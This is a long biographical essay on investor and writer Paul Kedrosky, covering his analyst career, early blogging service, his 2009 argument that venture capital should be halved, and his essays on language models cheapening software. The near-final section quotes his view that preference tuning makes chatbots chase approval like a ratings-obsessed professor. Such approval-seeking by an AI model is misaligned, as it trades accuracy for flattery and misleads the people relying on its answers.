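# Paul Kedrosky: career and ideas of a venture investor and writer on AI economics

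## From engineering to stock analysis, teaching and blogging

Paul Kedrosky is an investor and a writer on technology and finance who studied engineering in Canada and later settled in San Diego. Since 2025 journalists have quoted him mostly on his argument that spending on data centres for artificial intelligence has become a bubble, although he thinks the technology itself matters. Much of the dispute over this argument is about capital expenditure, or capex, the money that companies spend on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips.

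He had already gone against the consensus in another market when, as a fellow of the Kauffman Foundation, an American funder of research on entrepreneurship, he argued that venture capital had grown too large. Venture capital funds buy stakes in young private companies and usually last about ten years. Their money comes from limited partners, investors such as pension funds and endowments that do not manage the fund. Later he argued that language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next, would make software cheap. By then he had been a stock analyst, a professor, a venture partner and a blogger.

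Most published information about those years comes from short biographies on the websites of conferences, speakers' bureaus and publishers. The Milken Institute, a Californian think tank, notes beneath its biography that speakers supply the text and the institute does not verify it. The others probably have the same origin. ideacity's *Paul Kedrosky*, a profile from a Toronto conference, and eSpeakers' *Paul Kedrosky*, from a booking service, list the magazines he has written for in the same order and end with the same phrase, "to name a few". Agreement between two such pages therefore adds little evidence. People with first-hand knowledge, such as an employer announcing an appointment or a reviewer who read the blog, are better sources.

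### Degrees, Compaq and HSBC James Capel

The ideacity profile gives the fullest account of his education: an engineering degree from Carleton University in Ottawa, an MBA from Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, and a doctorate from the University of Western Ontario. None of the biographies dates the degrees, and other profiles describe them differently. The profile at Edge, an online publisher of essays by scientists and writers, lists a master's degree in finance instead of the MBA and a doctorate in the economics of technology. It includes a joke that he uses the doctorate mostly for bluffing outside poker, which suggests he wrote the profile himself. VCDir's *Paul Kedrosky*, an investor directory entry, also lists the finance degree but gives the doctorate's field as information technology.

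The MBA and the finance degree are probably the same degree, since many MBA students specialise in finance. The subject of the doctorate is harder to determine because none of the biographies includes the thesis title, and a thesis on how firms adopt computers, for example, would fit either label.

His first known employer was Compaq, the American maker of personal computers, where he held "various positions", according to ideacity. According to VCDir, he started in technology sales and marketing, which may refer to his work at Compaq. He then became a technology analyst at HSBC James Capel, a brokerage owned by the bank HSBC.

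A brokerage's analyst follows a group of listed companies, usually in one industry. The analyst reads their accounts, questions their managers, forecasts their sales and profits, and uses the forecasts to estimate what a share should be worth. The brokerage's clients receive a report recommending that they buy, hold or sell, but they seldom pay for it directly. The brokerage earns commission when they trade, and its bankers may earn much larger fees by selling new shares for the companies the analyst covers, so a "sell" recommendation can lose the firm business. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, the job also became more public. One former Bear Stearns analyst of internet stocks told PBS Frontline about constant travel and requests to appear on television, and said he had not given much thought to why he never issued a "sell".

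Few details are available about Kedrosky's own work as an analyst. *Paul Kedrosky Named Executive Director of The von Liebig Center* (2005), a press release from the Jacobs School of Engineering at the University of California, San Diego, credits him with founding the technology research practice at HSBC James Capel's Canadian firm. Edge adds that he was among the first analysts to cover internet companies and that he made "early and timely calls" in networking and communications. Neither text names a company he followed or a recommendation he made, so readers cannot check whether the calls were timely.

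The Edge text also states that transactions in which he had some part created more than $1 billion of public market value. A nearly identical sentence in the San Diego release puts the figure at more than $3 billion, which may include venture deals as well as share issues. Both figures measure how the stock market valued some technology companies, not what he earned for clients, and having a part in a transaction could mean leading it or only writing about it.

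### Vancouver, San Diego and Ventures West

By the summer of 2000 he was teaching at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. Evidence beyond the biographies comes from the slides of a guest talk, kept by the UC San Diego library, which present him as a UBC professor on a title page dated 18 July 2000. In the talk, *Technology Strategy*, Kedrosky (2000) asked why people buy new technology and why some of it spreads faster than the rest. His answer included savings of time or money, but also whether a product fits what buyers already value, how complicated it is, whether they can try it first, and how easily they can explain it to others. He told the audience that early adopters care more about the technology itself than about its application, and sometimes buy before the marketing has begun. If that is right, a company that mistakes their enthusiasm for general demand will overestimate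 its market.

The ideacity profile gives his field at UBC as information technology. It also lists visiting professorships at Queen's and UC San Diego, and a new appointment as executive director of UBC's W. Maurice Young Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital Research Centre. He took that post well before he became known as a critic of the venture capital industry.

Kedrosky was also a venture partner at Ventures West at some time before August 2005. The San Diego release describes Ventures West as a $500-million venture firm. A venture partner typically finds and advises companies for a firm, often part-time, without a full partner's say in running the firm. Neither the release nor VCDir, which repeats the claim, names the investments he worked on.

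On 16 August 2005 UC San Diego's Jacobs School of Engineering announced that Kedrosky would be executive director of its von Liebig Center, which helps to turn university research into companies. The appointment is well sourced because his employer announced it, but the release's account of his earlier life probably came from him and is less reliable. He was responsible for long-range planning, external relations and expanding the centre's seed investments and teaching, while Steve Halpern, the managing director, kept charge of daily operations. The Milken Institute's biography correctly calls him a former director of the centre, though the title may suggest more management than the job involved. eSpeakers lists him as a Distinguished Fellow of the same centre and places him in British Columbia, so the fellowship may have come first.

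Sources also differ on how many companies he founded. The ideacity profile, which dates from his time at UBC, lists four, while the later San Diego release lists three.

### GrokSoup

GrokSoup, the best documented of his ventures, was a free service for people who wanted a weblog but could not write web pages by hand. A second biography, Edge's *Paul Kedrosky*, credits him with "the first hosted blogging site". "Hosted" means the service keeps the pages on its own machines, so the user only has to type an entry into a form.

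Felix Salmon, a Reuters blogger who reviewed Kedrosky's blog for *Time* in 2011, dated GrokSoup to 1999, when in his words "blogging barely existed". The year is well established, but the order of launches is less certain. A Stanford student history of blogging, *from then to now* (2004), puts GrokSoup after Blogger, which launched that August and came to dominate the field.

Blogger was not the only rival. Open Diary had been running since 1998, according to a history of blogging published by Themeisle, a maker of website designs. Open Diary's members kept their pages on the service and commented on one another's writing. These were online diaries, whereas "weblog" at the time often meant a dated list of links with remarks. Pitas is therefore a stronger counterexample to Kedrosky's claim. Andrew Smales, a programmer in Toronto, launched it in July 1999, and Newswatch's *A Brief History of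 Weblogs* (2003) credits him with the first do-it-yourself blog tool. Pitas was also a hosted service. According to Newswatch, Blogger let people store their blogs on their own servers, while with the other tools a blog's address began with the name of the host.

The Edge biography is right only if GrokSoup opened before July 1999 and Open Diary falls outside the definition. The student history counts against the first condition, though it gives no month for GrokSoup. *The Cult of Blog*, an eWeek magazine article from the early years of these services, dates the appearance of free blogging tools from early 1999 and names GrokSoup among them, but gives no specific date for it. The evidence indicates that Kedrosky built one of the early services of this kind, in the same year as Pitas and Blogger, but the dates don't establish that his was the first. GrokSoup did not become the leading service.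 eWeek reported that Blogger was generally considered the best of the group, and Google bought Blogger's maker in 2003.

### Columns, Infectious Greed and the financial crisis

By then Kedrosky was also writing for newspapers. Both ideacity and eSpeakers describe him as best known for his column in the *National Post*, a Canadian daily. By 2005, according to the San Diego release, he had written more than 300 articles, academic and otherwise, for outlets including *The Economist*, *Harvard Business Review* and *The Wall Street Journal*, and had appeared on CNN, CNBC and the PBS NewsHour.

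His blog, Infectious Greed, eventually overtook the column. It was well established by the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and in March 2010 24/7 Wall St. (2010) included it among the twenty best financial blogs, describing it as a running commentary on capital markets, economic trends and complex financial instruments. It also mentioned that Kedrosky had ranked books about the crisis by how much swearing they contained. Salmon liked how the blog jumped from sports to markets to algorithms, and thought it easier to list what did not interest Kedrosky. Naked Capitalism's *the 20 most influential blogs in financial media* (2011) ranked Infectious Greed second, behind Naked Capitalism itself and ahead of Paul Krugman's blog and *The Economist*.

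Some of his arguments from the crisis appear in columns he wrote for The Daily Beast, an online news magazine, between October 2008 and April 2009. His author page there, *Paul Kedrosky*, lists the columns with short summaries and describes him as a strategist with Ten Asset Management, a Southern California firm that managed money for institutions.

In his column of 25 November 2008, Kedrosky observed that Americans move house very readily, partly to take better jobs elsewhere. Falling prices make this harder, because an owner whose house is worth less than the mortgage cannot sell without finding the difference in cash, and so may stay put and turn down the better job. A fall in house prices can therefore damage the labour market, even for people who are still paying their mortgages on time. The reasoning is sound, but renters are free to leave, and an owner in difficulty can let the house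 or default on the loan. The damage is large only where many owners owe more than their homes would fetch and few of them let or default.

A month earlier, he had compared the dollar's sharp rise during an American banking crisis to a temporary shortage of life jackets. People on a sinking ship will pay a great deal for a life jacket, and the price reflects their panic much more than the jacket's quality. On this view, the dollar would fall back once the panic passed. It reached a new high in March 2009 and then declined for the rest of the year, so Kedrosky was right about the direction but some months early. His advice of 4 December 2008, that investors should prepare for both inflation and deflation, may have been prudent, but it is harder to judge because no outcome could have proved it wrong.

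In other columns he criticised people whose incentives he distrusted. He argued in December 2008 that some of the investors in Bernard Madoff's fraudulent fund knew it was a ruse and did not care. In February 2009 he attacked Alan Greenspan, the former Federal Reserve chairman, for recommending that the government nationalise banks, and saw a conflict of interest in the advice. The following month he welcomed the White House's hard line with the carmakers and mocked Republicans for coddling executives who had performed badly.

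On 14 December 2010, a new Kedrosky blog went live at the financial news company Bloomberg, as Benzinga's *Paul Kedrosky Now On Bloomberg* (2010) reported. His finance posts moved there, while the rest stayed on Infectious Greed. Salmon thought readers would lose little from the split except some of the odd juxtapositions, and he expected the blog to last for many years. Kedrosky meanwhile worked as an analyst for CNBC, the business television channel, and his biographies at Edge and VCDir list him as a contributing editor at Bloomberg.

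By March 2019 Kedrosky had given up blogging. According to Om Malik, a technology writer and investor who had followed him since his days as an analyst, he had replaced the blog with articles for Bloomberg and a great many tweets. Malik didn't find these the same as the blog, and recommended Kedrosky's new email newsletter.

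## The case for a smaller venture capital industry

While he was writing about the financial crisis, Kedrosky was a senior fellow of the Kauffman Foundation in Kansas City. According to Roush, in *The Kauffman Foundation*, the foundation's president, Carl Schramm, asked how the country could create another 300 to 1,000 fast-growing firms a year. Kedrosky argued that the United States had about twice as much venture capital as it could use well.

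Kedrosky's Daily Beast author page, which carries columns from spring 2009, lists him as a senior fellow at the Kauffman Foundation. *Is there any way to stop the brain drain to Wall St.?* (Kedrosky, 2011) still gave a Kauffman email address for him in April 2011, and Edge later listed him as a former senior fellow. At the foundation, he worked on entrepreneurship, innovation and "the future of risk capital". A biography from Startupfest, a conference for founders, says he also looked for new programmes the foundation might run.

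The argument appeared on 10 June 2009 in the Kauffman Foundation's *Right Sizing the U.S. Venture Capital Industry* (2009), a short paper by Kedrosky.

### Who needs venture capital

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's American trade body, attributed about 17 percent of American GDP to companies that had taken venture money. Its members also liked to mention Google, Microsoft, Starbucks and Cisco. Kedrosky replied, in a passage that Kellblog's *Kedrosky* quotes, that funding a company does not show that it couldn't have raised money elsewhere.

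The 17 percent figure also overstates these companies' share of GDP. Thomson Reuters' *Venture Capital Performance Statistics Decline Across All Time Horizons* (2009) puts their 2006 revenue at $2.3 trillion, which is almost exactly 17 percent of that year's GDP. But GDP counts only the value each firm adds, while revenue includes the cost of everything the firm bought from others.

Kedrosky's own evidence came from the Inc. 500, Inc. magazine's yearly list of the fastest-growing private companies in the United States. Of some 900 companies on the list between 1997 and 2007, only about 16 percent had taken venture money. The sample is skewed because companies leave the list when they go public, and venture funds push their best companies to do so. Venture funds also back well under 1 percent of new American firms, so 16 percent of the fastest growers is a large share. The figure is good evidence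 that most growth companies manage without venture capital, but weak evidence of how much the others need it.

### The returns table

Kedrosky then argued that venture capital no longer paid off for investors. In his table, venture funds returned 8 percent over ten years, less than small-company shares, while the S&P 500 index of large companies fell 27 percent.

The table appears to mix cumulative returns, which measure the total gain or loss over a period, with annual returns, the yearly rates that would produce those totals. Thomson Reuters gives the S&P 500's return for the ten years to December 2008 as −3.0 percent a year, which compounds to a loss of about 26 percent, so Kedrosky's figure of −27 must be cumulative. Venture benchmarks normally use annual rates. If the 8 percent for venture capital is an annual rate, it compounds to a gain of about 116 percent over ten years, comfortably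 more than small-company shares returned.

The published benchmarks do not support the 8 percent in either unit. Cambridge Associates, an investment adviser, compiles the index that the NVCA uses. The NVCA's *Venture Capital Industry Saw Short Term Performance Improvements* (2010) gives the index's ten-year return to December 2008 as 35.0 percent a year. Thomson Reuters, using a different set of funds, reported 15.5 percent. Kedrosky's one-year figure of −17 is close to Cambridge's −16.5, but his five-year figure of −2 is far below its 7.1. On the data available when he wrote, venture capital had not fallen behind over ten years.

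In *5 questions with Paul Kedrosky*, an interview about the paper, Kedrosky told Constance Loizos that ten-year returns would drop from 35 percent "on an end-to-end basis" to below zero by the end of 2009. An end-to-end return is the yearly rate an investor would earn by buying all the funds at their value at the start of the period and selling them at their value at the end, counting the cash paid in between. Cash paid out early raises that rate sharply, and venture funds had paid out enormous sums in 1999, near the start of the ten years. Investors as a group did not earn 35 percent a year for a decade, which would have multiplied their money twentyfold. Even the funds of 1995, the best year in the Cambridge data, returned only about six times what investors had paid in.

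The ten-year return fell as the exits of 1999, the sales and stock-market listings through which funds turned their stakes into cash, dropped out of the ten-year window. NVCA's *Venture Capital Performance as of Q2 2009 Impacted by Poor Exit Market* (2009) recorded a return of 26.2 percent in March 2009 and 14.3 percent in June. The return then fell to 8.4 percent in September and −0.9 percent in December, as Kedrosky had forecast.

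Kedrosky's premise was sound, though his table was poor evidence for it. A simpler measure also supports the premise. According to NVCA, at the end of 2009 the funds started in each year from 1999 onwards had paid out or still held a total of between 0.85 and 1.14 times the money that limited partners had put in. The youngest funds had had little time to earn anything, but those from 1999 and 2000 were near the end of their lives and still below 1.

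### Too much money, or too few listings

Kedrosky offered three possible causes: too much capital, a shrunken market for exits, and an industry too attached to computing and telecommunications, where he thought the best years for early investors had passed. He put the most weight on the excess capital. Funds with more money to invest bid against one another for the same companies, which raises the price of each stake, and then also back weaker companies. Paying more for a stake does not raise what buyers later pay for the company, so the return on each dollar falls.

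Kedrosky wrote that "It is a mistake to say that the problem is the exit market". He thought venture capitalists could no longer produce the kind of company that stock-market investors would buy. Dave Kellogg, who ran the software company Mark Logic, disagreed on his blog, Kellblog. In the 1990s a company with $30 million of sales that was growing fast and breaking even could go public. By 2009 he knew of growing companies with more than $100 million of sales that could not, because the market for new listings had closed and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had made it more expensive for public companies to produce their accounts. He argued that with so few companies listing, nobody could know what investors would pay. The NVCA's president, Mark Heesen, made a similar argument and called for eight to ten times as many listings.

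Cambridge Associates (2009) reported that venture-backed listings fell from an average of 202 a year in 1993 to 2000 to 49 a year in 2001 to 2008, while acquisitions doubled from 165 to 330. The share of exits that made money fell from between 60 and 65 percent to between 24 and 47 percent. The firm blamed an oversupply of companies, which venture funds had created by raising so much money. Kedrosky gives the same explanation, but the figures are also consistent with Kellogg's. Listings usually pay much better than acquisitions, so losing about 150 of them a year would lower the share of profitable exits even if no fund had raised too much.

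CBS News' *Angels Go Where VCs Fear To Tread* objected that the paper treated all venture firms alike, when funds of $500 million or more behave very differently from those of $100 million or less. Size matters because a larger fund needs more valuable exits to earn the same multiple. By Cambridge's arithmetic, a $250 million fund must produce about $563 million to double its investors' money after the managers take their fifth of the profit. If it owns 15 percent of each company at exit, the companies must be worth about $3.8 billion in total. On the same model, a $750 million fund needs six companies worth nearly $1 billion each, which Cambridge called "clearly a heroic assumption". Of the funds that had more than doubled investors' money, 93 percent were smaller than $250 million.

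The objection is a fair criticism of the paper, but less so of Kedrosky. In the interview, he called the previous ten years a failed experiment in "megafunds" and recommended small funds such as First Round Capital, which had raised $125 million. He blamed limited partners for the size of the large funds, since pension managers don't lose their jobs for choosing a famous firm.

Kedrosky thought small funds made sense because software companies had become cheap to start. Free open-source programs, low-cost hardware and internet distribution had cut the money a software company needed to perhaps a quarter of what it was fifteen years earlier. He made an exception for biotechnology. Kenney and Zysman (2018), in *Unicorns, Cheshire cats, and the new dilemmas of entrepreneurial finance*, also found that new firms had become cheaper and faster to form after 2000. But the total demand for capital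 also depends on the number of companies and on what each spends after its first product works. Lower startup costs can encourage more people to start companies, and the successful ones may then need a great deal of money to outgrow their rivals.

### Why half?

Kedrosky wanted venture investment to return from about $25 billion a year to $12 billion. Suppose investors put in $25 billion a year and later get $25 billion back, which is close to the record of funds started after 1998. If $12 billion had produced the same exits, they would have received 2.1 times their money, or about 16 percent a year over five years. Returns would improve this way if the weakest funds disappeared, but if every fund shrank equally and missed half of its successful companies, investors would still only get their money back.

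His other calculation compared venture investment with American GDP. The share had been under 0.1 percent for most of the 1980s, reached 1.1 percent in 2000 and was 0.19 percent when he wrote. With GDP at about $14.7 trillion, returning to 0.1 percent would have cut investment from roughly $28 billion to a little under $15 billion, also a reduction of about half. But the 1980s economy had far less software and no commercial internet, and it is not clear why 2009 should have needed the same share. Both calculations use an earlier, smaller industry as the model, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to.

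Fred Wilson, a New York venture capitalist, had reached a similar answer six weeks earlier by starting from exits. In *The venture capital math problem*, Wilson (2009) assumed that funds raised $25 billion a year and had to return three times that, or $75 billion, before fees. Since venture funds together own about half of a company when it is sold, exits would have to total $150 billion a year. He guessed the real total at $100 billion, enough to support only $15–17 billion of new investment.

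The guess was probably too high. Cambridge's figures for 2007, a good year, show 86 listings of companies worth $311 million on average, plus $28.4 billion of acquisitions, for a total of about $55 billion. That total excludes acquisitions at undisclosed prices, but by Wilson's method it would support only about $9 billion a year.

The economists Steven Kaplan and Josh Lerner drew a more hopeful conclusion in "It Ain't Broke" (2010). Funds raised when investors commit little money have tended to earn good returns, so Kaplan and Lerner expected the fall in fundraising after the crisis to improve returns. They agreed with Kedrosky that less money means better returns, but they saw the decline as the low point of a cycle that would correct itself, while he thought the industry had to become permanently smaller.

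### Later work at Kauffman

Kedrosky also wrote several papers with Dane Stangler, a Kauffman colleague, on how many companies Americans start. In the main one, *Financialization and Its Entrepreneurial Consequences* (2011), they argued that finance was taking people who might have founded firms. Finance and insurance had grown to more than 8 percent of GDP, from a peak of about 6 percent before the Great Depression, and the share of MIT graduates entering finance rose from 18 percent in 2003 to almost 25 percent in 2006. These figures don't prove the claim, since nobody knows how many of those graduates would otherwise have started a company, and Kedrosky and Stangler acknowledged that causation was hard to establish. Their estimate of the benefit is also inconsistent. They expected a smaller financial sector to raise the rate of business creation by two or three percentage points and to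 yield "several thousand" new firms a year, but the United States has more than five million firms with employees, so two points would mean over 100,000.

Stronger support for the 2009 paper came from the foundation's own investments. In *We Have Met the Enemy… and He Is Us*, Mulcahy, Weeks and Bradley (2012) examined 100 venture funds that Kauffman had invested in over twenty years. Kedrosky was not an author, but they thank him among their "colleagues and readers". They compared the funds' returns with what Kauffman would have earned by putting the same money, on the same dates, into an index of small public companies. This method avoids the mixed units of Kedrosky's table and the distortion of early payouts. After fees, 62 of the 100 funds failed to beat the public market. Only 20 beat it by more than 3 percent a year, and half of those had begun investing before 1995.

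Large funds did poorly here too, with only four of the 30 funds larger than $400 million doing better than small-company shares. Mulcahy and colleagues blamed the limited partners, as Kedrosky had. Investors kept agreeing to terms under which managers typically charged 2 percent of the committed money each year, so a $500 million fund paid its managers $10 million annually whether or not it made a profit. These results come from one foundation's portfolio and may not be typical, but Kauffman's managers were not obviously poor at choosing funds. A 2009 comparison with similar investors placed the foundation's private investments, which included buyout funds, in the top quarter.

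### After 2009

The industry did shrink at first. Cambridge Associates counted only $8.3 billion of new commitments in the first three quarters of 2009 and expected about $12 billion for the year, which happened to be the level Kedrosky wanted for annual investment. But the money that limited partners paid into American venture funds passed its 2008 level again in 2011, according to the NVCA's yearbook (NVCA, 2026).

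| Year | Paid in by limited partners ($bn) | Assets under management ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 26.9 | 211 |
| 2009 | 18.2 | 217 |
| 2011 | 27.9 | 255 |
| 2015 | 36.8 | 364 |
| 2021 | 166.8 | 1,240 |
| 2024 | 125.2 | 1,300 |

Venture investment reached $320 billion in 2025, about 1 percent of GDP and close to the 2000 share, which Kedrosky had treated as an aberration. Two-thirds of it went into deals of $100 million or more, many of them for AI companies. The remaining $105 billion or so was still about 0.34 percent of GDP, well above the 0.19 percent he thought excessive. Investment in the first nine months of 2026 totaled $515.8 billion, 82.7 percent of it in AI, according to NVCA's quarterly monitor (2026).

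The halving therefore failed as a forecast. Kedrosky was right that software companies had become cheap to start, but many became expensive to expand, and they did much of their expansion before going public. The median company that went public in 2025 had taken its first venture money almost eight years earlier. Investors outside the traditional industry, such as sovereign wealth funds and large corporations, also supplied at least $80 billion of the 2025 total.

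Returns are a fairer test of his advice than the industry's growth, because an industry can grow and still disappoint its investors. Funds that started in 2009–2012 could buy early stakes in companies such as Uber and Stripe at low prices. As a group they did much better than the funds of the decade before, so a limited partner who left the industry in 2009 would have missed some of its best years. This fits his view that less money improves returns, but it fits Kaplan and Lerner's view better, because returns recovered without a lasting cut in the industry's size.

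The venture industry of the 2021 boom looks more like the one Kedrosky described. Between 2021 and 2024, limited partners paid about $160 billion more into venture funds than they got back. Slotsky and Carneal report in *US PE/VC Benchmark Commentary* that Cambridge's venture index returned 21.1 percent in 2025, but that figure includes the funds' own estimates of their unsold companies' value.

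## SK Ventures, MIT and the claim that AI makes software cheap

Two years after he recommended small venture funds, Kedrosky was investing through one, SK Ventures. It makes seed investments, buying stakes in companies that are just starting out. It looks for founders with deep scientific or technical knowledge of their field, according to a 2016 copy of the firm's website in Dealroom's *SK Ventures*. According to the same text, Eric Norlin, an organiser of technology conferences, founded the firm in May 2011 to invest around the themes of two of his conferences, Defrag and Glue. Other biographies call Kedrosky a co-founder. This may only be a difference in wording, since the firm's first blog post, from September 2015, describes both men as investing since 2011.

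Wealthfront, which manages people's savings with software, is the best-known company to have publicly welcomed SK Ventures as an investor. The Swiss bank UBS agreed to buy Wealthfront for $1.4 billion in January 2022, but they called off the deal that September, and Wealthfront listed on Nasdaq in December 2025. The listing is evidence that SK Ventures picked at least one company that lasted, but judging whether the firm's investors did well would require knowing the size and price of its stake.

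Kedrosky is also a research fellow at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, which studies how technology changes business and work. The Milken Institute's biography lists his subject as AI and the future of work but gives no start date for the fellowship and no publications. The page appears to date from the institute's 2024 conference, so he probably held the fellowship by then. His best-known arguments about AI appeared in newsletters and interviews, not in academic papers.

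He and Norlin started their newsletter, *Irregular Ideas with Paul Kedrosky & Eric Norlin of SKV*, on Substack in 2021 with posts on trust and sports betting. It turned to AI in March 2023 and stopped that October. He now publishes at paulkedrosky.com, which runs on Ghost and links to his X account, @pkedrosky. His *Plans and Pricing* page lists a free tier, a $15-a-month tier with a daily brief and notes on the risks of exchange-traded funds, and a $60 tier that adds simulations, data on AI model prices and a monthly video briefing. AI was still a main subject in late 2026. In *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong* (Kedrosky, 2026), he compared the AI boom with railways, electrification and fibre optics.

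### Society's technical debt

On 21 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, Kedrosky and Norlin published "Society's Technical Debt and Software's Gutenberg Moment". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quoted its central claim on his blog within a week. Feld (2023) called the essay "interesting and important" in *When LLMs Collide With Software Development and Economics*.

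Kedrosky and Norlin argued that each wave of new technology begins when something expensive becomes "cheap enough to waste". Processors, storage and bandwidth had all become that cheap, but software had not. People still typed it by hand, much as they had decades earlier, and companies paid them more than workers in comparable jobs. This made programs expensive, so people wrote fewer of them. Kedrosky and Norlin gave the example of a small program to connect several web services, for which a freelance developer might charge $10,000. A shop that would gain only $3,000 from such a program would go without it. They called all this missing software society's technical debt.

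High wages do not prove that the economy makes too little of something, because the shop is right not to buy a program at $10,000. But the forecast depends only on the weaker premise that many people would want programs at a much lower price. Kedrosky and Norlin admitted that nobody can know how many. The number matters to the industry because, if the price of a program falls by 90 percent, total spending on software grows only if people buy more than ten times as many programs.

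They expected language models to bring down the price of software because code is "predictable and grammatical". Programming languages have small vocabularies and strict rules, and programmers solve the same problems repeatedly, which makes code easier for a model to predict. In a chart of occupations, they put software engineers in the corner for orderly, rule-bound work and architects in the opposite corner. They argued that once anyone could produce a program by describing it, its cost would approach zero and people without training would write software for themselves, much as printing had allowed more people to produce books.

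A blogger who assesses technical debt for a living replied a week later in *Paul Kedrosky & Eric Norlin of SKV know nothing about software*. To programmers, technical debt means the future work that a hasty solution creates, not a lack of programs. The blogger expected AI to produce a great deal of it, because people would generate code they did not understand and could not repair. The blogger also pointed out that besides writing code, somebody has to find out what users need, design the system, test it and keep it running. If writing code is 30 percent of a project's cost, making it free cuts the bill by 30 percent, which is useful but not a Gutenberg moment. Much of the world's code already came from low-wage countries, and open-source programs had long been free to license but still cost money to run.

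### "AI Isn't Good Enough"

Five months later, in *AI Isn't Good Enough*, Kedrosky and Norlin (2023) sounded much less hopeful. They began with a shortage of American workers. The labour force would have had almost five million more people if it had kept growing in line with its history and with GDP. They argued that companies automate when labour becomes scarce and expensive, and that language models were the first automation to suit tasks that people can do but cannot spell out step by step. But they called the current models "mostly crap" because they hallucinated, lacked knowledge of narrow fields, and had out-of-date training data.

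Kedrosky and Norlin drew on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo to argue that mediocre AI could be worse than none. Automation removes workers from a task, but it also makes the task cheaper, and the savings create demand for labour elsewhere. If a machine costing $19 an hour replaces a worker costing $20, the worker loses the job and the economy gains only $1 an hour. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation". If the machine costs $2 an hour, the worker still loses the job, but there is $18 an hour to spend on something else. Kedrosky and Norlin thought that AI in 2023 was good enough to displace many people but too weak to produce the larger saving. One sign of this, in their view, was that a company had saved money merely by shifting work to its customers, as when a caller must hunt for the question that an automated call centre can answer.

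The argument about displacement is sound, but it fits the labour shortage poorly. The vacancies they described were in restaurants, shops, factories and the trades, while their examples of automation were contracts, software and call centres, so the displaced workers would be unlikely to fill those vacancies. The size of the productivity gain was also uncertain. Confino (2023), in *Why current-generation A.I. is 'mostly crap'*, contrasted the essay with an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey of gains of 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year through 2040. The lower figure would look a lot like so-so automation, but the higher one would add up to more than 10 percent over the period.

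Kedrosky and Norlin included software among the bad examples. They wrote that automating it was mostly producing "more crap and unmaintainable software", which is close to what the hostile blogger had predicted in March. The two essays are compatible if the first describes where prices end up and the second describes the tools of 2023. In August they asked for entirely new developer tools and expected a second wave of AI, lasting until about 2030, with cheap chips and smaller, specialised models. They did not acknowledge that this was a postponement, though in March they had written that the technical debt was "about to contract", which does not sound like a forecast for 2030.

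### Code in 2026

The price of writing code has since collapsed, roughly as predicted in the March essay. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The blogger's objection that AI could manage only trivial code is therefore out of date. However, an AI laboratory is an unusually early adopter, and the increase in code does not imply an equal increase in useful software.

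Programmers elsewhere describe smaller gains. In July 2026, O'Bryant (2026) estimated in *2x, not 10x* that the improvement was perhaps twofold. The models he used could add a button, click it and confirm that it worked, but could not reliably judge whether there was a more maintainable way to organise the program. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reported the main finding of a retreat on the future of software development that month, which was that the bottleneck had moved from generating code to verifying it. When one step becomes nearly free, the remaining steps make up nearly all of the cost. This is the blogger's point about the rest of the job, and it has held up better than the one about trivial code.

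In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) combined the two positions. He expected the price of most software to collapse, but argued that people who hand over their understanding of a program to AI cannot take responsibility for it. He made exceptions for prototypes and "personal software" (programs people make for their own use), where nobody needs to read the code, and for cyberattacks, where the risk falls on somebody else. Kedrosky and Norlin had personal software in mind when they wrote of a world where anyone can write a program. Their forecast looks strongest for such programs and weakest for banks and hospitals, which have to know why their systems do what they do.

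### Loose grammar engines

Kedrosky gave his fullest account of how language models work to the economist Paul Krugman on 3 December 2025, calling them "loose grammar engines" (Krugman 2025, *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*). Software, law and English all have rules about what can follow what. A model takes in a huge number of examples, stores the patterns as numerical weights, and uses them to predict what comes next. It draws on words far back in the text as well as the previous one, because they can change what should follow. The transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, handles these distant connections well. Kedrosky thought that even Google had not expected a translation tool to produce so much apparent knowledge.

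A model's continuation reflects whoever wrote its training text, and a colleague of Kedrosky's had worked out that the typical author resembled a 37-year-old man on Reddit. Kedrosky therefore warned that a chatbot's advice was worth about as much as that man's. Companies then adjust their models according to which answers people prefer, and Kedrosky compared the result to a professor who is obsessed with student ratings and ends up caring only about being liked.

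He said that code is different because small errors have large effects. A program may stop working if one character changes, which gives the model a clear signal that the change was bad, whereas readers may disagree about whether changing one word made an essay better or worse. A model can therefore learn more from a limited amount of code than from the same amount of prose. He concluded that progress in programming is little evidence of progress towards artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most kinds of intellectual work, because "there could hardly be a better domain" for a language model than software.

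Kedrosky described this as a difference in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error. His description combines two stages of training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text, and its error depends on how much probability it gave to the piece that came next. Nobody runs the code at this stage, so a missing bracket that would crash a program may add no more to the error than an odd adjective in prose. The strong signal he had in mind comes later, in reinforcement learning, when the model writes a whole program, a computer tests it, and the training rewards attempts that pass. His conclusion still holds, but the advantage comes from automatic testing, which software shares with other subjects.

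### The cul-de-sac

Kedrosky also told Krugman that language models were "kind of at a cul-de-sac already". He said this was because developers had used up most of the free text on the public internet, which he called a Saudi Arabia of data, and because each further improvement cost more than the last. He said progress was levelling off sharply in almost every field outside software.

Rising costs alone do not show that a method has reached its limit. The scaling laws Kedrosky referred to, which relate a model's error to its training data and computing power, have always described diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power cuts the reducible part of the error by only about 11 percent, and the next 11 percent takes another tenfold increase. Progress slows if budgets stop growing or nobody finds a better method. Kedrosky had also predicted the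 limit before, in August 2023, when he and Norlin wrote that the first wave of language models would end within "the next year or two".

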